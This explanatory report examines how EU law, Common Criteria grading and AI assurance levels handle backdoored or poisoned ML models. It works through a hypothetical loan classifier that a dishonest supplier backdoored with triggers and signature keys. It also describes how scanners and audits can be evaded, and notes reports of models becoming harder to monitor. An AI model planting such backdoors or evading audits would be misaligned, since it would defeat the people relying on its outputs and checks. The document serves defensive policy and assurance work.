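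The draft's threat categories still don't fit these attacks perfectly. Poisoning the loan records counts as data poisoning, but if Snoogle tampered with the random numbers, it manipulated neither the training data nor a pre-trained component. The bank might classify that tampering as a model flaw, or as model evasion, which the draft defines broadly enough to include any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs.

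**A dishonest employee edits an honest supplier's model.** The edit happens after training, so it is unclear whether it counts as model poisoning under Article 15. If the supplier signed a hash of the original file before the edit, comparing the current file with that hash would expose the change. But the draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional IT security to other standards, so a provider that follows only prEN 18282 might overlook this defence, which is the easiest one available.

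In all three cases, a provider could almost certainly comply without finding the backdoor. The draft defines detection as a measure "intended to identify" attacks, so a scan meets the definition even if it misses the trigger. Scanners for hidden triggers miss backdoors, particularly when the attacker has prepared for them. The provider could document its scan, explain why it couldn't obtain a complete proof, record the remaining risk as accepted, and sign the declaration truthfully.

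A provider would find it harder to comply without searching at all. The provider decides which risks are relevant, and one that trained a small model on its own records might reasonably rule out a poisoned component, but a bank that bought its classifier from an outside firm would struggle to justify doing so.

Allowing alternative measures could lead to better evidence. A provider that can't rule out a backdoor by testing could offer a repeatable training run or a signed record of the weights. An auditor would learn more from either than from another thousand test applications. But the principle doesn't require the provider to choose an alternative that strong.

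Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can order the provider to correct a system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk. So if someone discovered the trigger later, the authority could act without first proving that the original assessment was wrong.

### The argument over vague terms

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the Act's "robustness" to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness. They find legal shortcomings in the provisions on both and hope that standards, Commission guidelines and benchmarks will address them. Until then, a provider and an auditor could use "robust" to refer to different tests.

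*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that no single level of robustness could suit every system. An assessor has to ask which aspect of performance should stay stable, and under which disturbances. The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. For the loan classifier, a regulator might want decisions to stay the same when the house number changes, but not when the income does. The paper finds that the planned standards aren't this detailed. It proposes general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a repository of methods that providers can add to.

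Before the Act was final, Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues at the Commission's research centre wrote in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) that there are limits to how well current techniques can secure AI models. They added that some technologies might not be ready for high-risk uses unless other measures made up for their weaknesses.

Their report also contains much of the reply to these critics. The Act's requirements apply to the whole system, so a provider can make up for a vulnerable model with protection elsewhere. The bank could check large loans by hand, limit how many applications a broker can submit, or replace the network with a small decision tree. On this reading, Article 15 requires providers to take measures in proportion to the risk, and a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the provider broke the law. The draft standard reflects the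 same reading.

A duty to make systems invulnerable would make little sense. Nobody can currently prove that a large network has no backdoor, so a law that required proof would ban such networks from high-risk uses. But a proportionate duty is still open to the complaint that it is vague, because it needs some way to tell a serious effort from a token one.

Lawmakers were more specific in the Omnibus, which bans systems that generate intimate images without consent unless, among other things, they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A similar explanation of "appropriate" in Article 15 would make it harder for a provider to rely on a fixed list of old attacks, though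 it wouldn't make backdoors detectable.

### Adversarial testing of the largest models

Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

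This duty is more explicit than Article 15, which doesn't prescribe adversarial testing, but its purpose is narrower. It addresses systemic risks, which are large-scale ones such as helping someone build a chemical weapon. A hidden preference for one broker's customers is far too small to count. If the bank's supplier builds an assistant for reading loan letters on one of these models, the model maker's tests may not cover loans, and the assistant's provider still has to meet Article 15.

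No harmonised standard supports Article 55. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission hadn't requested one as of October 2026. The Commission points providers to a Code of Practice, which doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

Outside verification is limited here too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

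### Dates and enforcement

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

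Many systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. A provider that first sells its loan classifier in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same design in 2029 without ever assessing it under Article 15.

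By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It can then limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products, but the overall level of protection must not fall.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply yet, so no authority can have penalised a provider for breaching that article. Once they apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

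Enforcement has so far been more active for general-purpose models. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

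### US rules for medical devices and bank models

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15, but its rules for medical devices and banks address some of the same problems. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to design and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. They must also submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale and a list of the device's software components. They send this evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to market the device, so a public agency sees it before the device is sold.

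"Reasonable assurance" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate". The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI named data poisoning and model evasion among the threats makers should consider. A list of software components helps an agency trace a known vulnerable library but wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights.

US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011. It focused on mistakes, such as building a model on bad data or using it for the wrong purpose, and said little about attackers. But it called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by competent people who are independent enough to object. The supervisors also expected banks to validate models bought from vendors, and to ask the vendors for test results and evidence of how the product was developed. Under that guidance, someone other than Snoogle would have had to review the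 loan classifier before the bank relied on it, whereas the AI Act leaves the pre-sale assessment to Snoogle.

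## How a certificate can state what remains unknown

If a bank's classifier is a large network, even an independent review can't show that it has no backdoor, so an auditor who certified that it had none would be guessing. The auditor can often support a narrower claim, such as that an attacker with a given amount of time, skill and access would fail, and can list on the certificate what remains unchecked.

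### Grading the attacker

Evaluators of smartcards and other security products already certify that a product resists attackers up to a certain grade, using the Common Criteria, an international set of rules for evaluating IT products. The EU has its own scheme based on these rules. According to the definitions on EUR-Lex (2025), the level on a certificate indicates how much work evaluators did to determine the product's resistance in its operational environment.

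Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) grades an attack by adding up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (known to a few people) |
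| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (custom-made), 9 (several custom-made kinds) |

The successful attack with the fewest points limits what the evaluators can certify:

| Points | Attacker needed | Evaluators can certify resistance to |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No grade |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
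| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

If a maker claims resistance to High attackers and the evaluators break the product with a 21-point attack, the product fails, although it could still qualify one grade lower.

In one worked example, a code of at least four different digits protects a terminal. Ruling out sequences such as 3456 leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes. On average the attacker needs 2,513 minutes, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment could do this, and the attack scores a single point.

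The point values are "not mathematically proven", and according to Common Criteria, several weaknesses that are each hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification scheme, only requires evaluators to report leftover weaknesses one grade above the certified one, because they typically wouldn't recognise harder ones. If a Basic certificate lists no leftover weaknesses, a buyer therefore still doesn't know whether a Moderate attacker could succeed.

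The names of the grades can mislead too. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, maps them to the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under this mapping, the Act's "high" level requires only demonstrated resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers.

### Why a learned model is harder to grade

Researchers who attack AI models usually measure effort in other units. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a tool for testing models, suggests measuring the size of the change to the input or the number of queries. For data poisoning, *RMF* (2024) finds that no single value represents the attacker's effort and uses four values, which the reader has to interpret separately.

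None of these converts directly into time and skill. Suppose a proficient broker needs 1,000 queries to find an altered application that the loan classifier approves. If the classifier answers ten queries a second, this takes less than two minutes. The attack scores 3 points, all for expertise, and the classifier gets no grade. If the bank accepts only 20 applications a week from each broker, the same attack takes 50 weeks. It then scores 19 points for time and 10 for needing access for more than a month. With the 3 for expertise, the total is 32, or Beyond High, even though the classifier is the same. If ten brokers shared the work, the attack would take five weeks and score 20.

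Common Criteria lets evaluators count protections in the product's operating environment, so the auditor may take the weekly limit into account. But the certificate must then name the limit, because the grade is no longer valid if the bank removes it.

A planted backdoor doesn't fit the scale. A customer who pays Snoogle, the dishonest supplier, to clean an application needs no skill, time or equipment, so the attack scores close to zero. An outsider without the key would have to forge a signature to use a signature backdoor, and that attack rates far Beyond High. An evaluator who never finds the backdoor won't score either attack.

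Evaluators also have less experience with attacks on language models than with attacks on smartcards. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a detailed guide to rating smartcard attacks, with examples of attack methods. For language models, a list of past attacks shows little about the next one. ETSI warns that, as people refine and share attacks, a system expected to resist High attackers may later resist only Basic ones. A program that automates an attack can cause this drop quickly.

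The auditor of the loan classifier should therefore describe the attackers it was tested against, and add a grade only where the points are meaningful. Another auditor could check a claim such as "Two proficient testers sent 100,000 altered applications over two weeks and did not get any refused applicant approved."

### Grading the audit

The certificate should also state how far the auditor relied on the provider's word. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are a scale for this, designed for companies that develop the most capable AI systems:

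| Level | What the auditor may see | What the auditor takes on trust | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through queries, including token probabilities; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026 |
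| AAL-3, high | All models, including weights, and training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat and that well-studied cryptography holds | Possibly late 2027 |

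Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. When they gave dates for those levels, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

A high level doesn't mean that a system is safe. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and report, with high confidence, that a company's protections are poor.

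The top two levels aren't feasible yet, mainly because the auditor would have to know that nothing is missing. Disabling one safety feature, or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, leaves few traces and can have large consequences. The auditor would also have to keep watching after the audit, since a company can make such a change in moments. The records that would reassure an auditor often contain the company's most valuable secrets. Secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but as of January researchers had tried this only on small models that weren't in commercial use. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

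To rule out material deception, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power, so that it couldn't train or run a large model in secret. They would check that the chips were genuine, destroying some samples to look for tampering. Several unconnected audit teams would work separately, and other teams would try to fool the monitoring itself. Employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden activity. In a conversation summarised by Lawfare, Brundage discussed the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety tests proof against deception. Cryptographic proofs can show which model gave an answer, but they don't reveal whether the company has a second, undisclosed model.

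Snoogle could pass an audit at either of the two lower levels, because both assume that the company isn't deceiving the auditor. At AAL-3 the auditor would have the weights and training records, but could still miss a backdoor planted through the random numbers unless the records showed where those numbers came from.

### An assurance case for the loan classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its author lists the doubts that could defeat each claim, answers as many as possible and shows which remain unanswered.

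Suppose the bank wants to approve loans of up to €10,000 automatically. It allows each broker at most 20 automatic approvals a week and checks the broker's repayment record after six months, or 26 weeks. If every loan from a dishonest broker were a total loss, the bank would lose at most

20 × 26 × €10,000 = €5.2 million

before the check. The main claim of the case is that the bank can use the classifier within these limits and survive the losses if someone controls its decisions. The results in this short version are invented:

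| Claim | Evidence | Open doubt | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier decides ordinary applications correctly | No errors on 1,000 random past applications | Next year's applicants may differ | An error rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence |
| Changing the amount by less than €100 doesn't reverse a refusal | Proofs for 940 of 1,000 refused applications | The verifier ran out of time on the other 60, and no proof covers other fields | A broker may find a change that works |
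| Customers get the audited model | A signed hash, checked on every server | Someone may break the chip's protection | An unnoticed substitute |
| Nobody planted a backdoor | A scan without an alarm; repeated training gave the same weights | The training data may contain poison, and a prepared attacker can evade the scan | Not established; no probability given |
| One dishonest broker can cost at most €5.2 million | Tests of the limits in the payment system | Brokers may cooperate, or repay for six months and then stop | Several times that amount |

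The fourth claim has no number because nobody knows how common backdoors are. An auditor who reported "99% free of backdoors" because the scan found none would be inventing the figure. The main claim doesn't depend on such a figure, because the limits on lending apply whether or not the classifier has a backdoor.

Confidence also falls when an argument depends on several claims. If the auditor is 95% sure of each of the other four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

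The choice of doubts matters as much as the evidence. If Snoogle wrote the case, it could fill the third column with doubts it had already answered. The bank should ask someone who gains nothing from the sale to add to the list, though the list will still omit any doubts that nobody thought of.

### Conditions, expiry and withdrawal

An accurate finding can become misleading within days if the provider changes the system. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". It can happen even when the model's weights stay the same, for example if someone relaxes a filter or sends some users to another model. They propose "live certification". Each certificate would name the version, the settings and how customers reach the system, and would be automatically flagged or downgraded when any of these changes materially.

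The auditor of the loan classifier could write:

> This certificate covers the file with the attached hash, running on the bank's servers with an approval cut-off of 0.5 and at most 20 automatic approvals per broker per week. Two proficient testers failed to break it in two weeks. We could not exclude a planted backdoor. The certificate expires after twelve months. It is suspended if the file, the cut-off or the limits change, or if anyone reports a successful attack.

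The bank can check most of these conditions by computer. If the hash no longer matches, the certificate lapses, and no one has to judge how much the change matters. This strict rule suits a classifier that the supplier updates once a year, but if the supplier retrained it every night, the certificate would lapse daily. Pascu's ENISA presentation *AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists retraining and continuous learning among the challenges of certifying AI. A looser rule would suspend the certificate only after a material change, but Brundage and colleagues note that experts don't yet agree on what counts as material.

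An expiry date accounts for changes outside the system, such as new attack methods. Product evaluators also have to deal with such changes, and according to ENISA, the Common Criteria require them to use the latest methods for assessing vulnerabilities and grading attackers.

Monitoring can reveal an attack that the audit missed, but only if the attack is large enough. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans a month and 3% of borrowers normally default. It expects about 30 defaults from each month's loans, give or take five or six, so it would notice twenty extra defaults but not five. It also has to wait for borrowers to stop paying. If many customers used the same trigger, the bank might notice sooner that unusually many approved amounts ended in the same two digits, but with a signature backdoor each cleaned application can look different.

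Withdrawing the certificate depends on someone reporting the incident. Snoogle has a strong incentive not to report it, so the bank should send its own reports to the auditor. Withdrawal also doesn't recover the loans already paid out.

### Limiting the harm

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, Herpig (2020) recommended that decision-makers require fail-safes and resiliency measures for AI systems. The bank's simplest fail-safe is to switch the classifier off and let staff decide, which works only if the bank still employs people who can make those decisions. Other measures reduce the damage done before anyone knows something is wrong.

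The bank could require a second model from another source to agree before approving a loan. Snoogle's trigger would have no planned effect on a model that Snoogle never touched. The protection weakens if both models were trained on the same poisoned records, or if a broker can search for an application that both approve. Requiring both approvals can also turn away more good applicants. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of them, up to 10% will fail to get both approvals. The rule doesn't help an applicant whom a backdoored model wrongly refuses, unless the bank sends every disagreement to a member of staff.

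Human review of large loans fails if the attacker asks for small ones. With a threshold of €10,000, a broker can submit dozens of applications for €9,900. The bank can respond by also reviewing a random sample of small approvals. If staff review a share *r* of them and recognise a bad one with probability *h*, the average number of bad approvals up to the first that they catch is

1 / (*rh*).

If reviewers check 5% and recognise half, that is 40 loans, or at most €400,000. A broker who needs only one loan still has a 97.5% chance of avoiding detection. Reviewers do worse if they follow the classifier's recommendation, so the bank should have them decide before they see it. They may also miss a forged payslip that deceived the classifier.

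A cap on lending limits the loss even if nobody detects any of the bad loans. A cap per broker fails when brokers cooperate or one person registers several firms. A cap on the bank's total automatic lending each day still works in these cases, but honest applicants will have to wait on busy days. A cap on lending doesn't help people whom the classifier wrongly refuses, and a hospital can't use a cap to limit the harm of a missed tumour.

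The bank should run all these controls itself, outside the classifier. If Snoogle's software counted the approvals, Snoogle could also stop counting.

### Whether to certify at all

Some critics would rather have no certificate for a property that nobody can test, because a customer or a busy regulator may remember the word "certified" and forget the conditions. Cullen and colleagues raised the same worry about robustness certificates. A certificate can even increase the risk. If it halves the chance of a successful attack but the bank responds by tripling its lending limits, the expected loss rises by half.

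The audit market can make this worse. Brundage and colleagues favour graded audits, but they warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking and that flexible ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. They want the industry to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

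Defenders of graded assurance reply that the bank will buy a classifier anyway. If one supplier allows auditors to repeat the training run and another offers only test scores, a grade helps the bank choose, even though neither supplier can rule out a backdoor. An insurer can charge less for the better-documented system, and the bank can set its lending limits according to what remains unproved. This argument depends on someone using the grade, and the bank wastes its money if it would buy the same classifier and set the same limits whatever the certificate stated.

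Others would bar systems from some uses if nobody can adequately check them. Their case is strongest where one wrong decision can kill people and no cap or reviewer can prevent the harm in time. Even without an attacker, testing can't show that a system fails as rarely as such uses require. The European Commission's research centre came close to this position in its 2023 report on the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

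Loan officers can be bribed too, but each one handles a limited number of applications, whereas a backdoor trigger works in every bank that uses the same model. A bank that decides against using a large network also needn't go back to paper, since a small decision tree may be enough.

The last two camps disagree less than it seems, because both can ask whether the user can limit the harm without trusting the model. A bank that issues automatic loans of up to €10,000 mostly can, so a graded certificate with conditions seems reasonable. If a network alone decides whether to shut down a reactor, the operator can't limit the harm this way, and no available grade would make up for that. The critics' point about wording applies in both cases, and a regulator could partly address it by requiring the unproved claims to appear on the certificate's first page, in the same type size as the grade.
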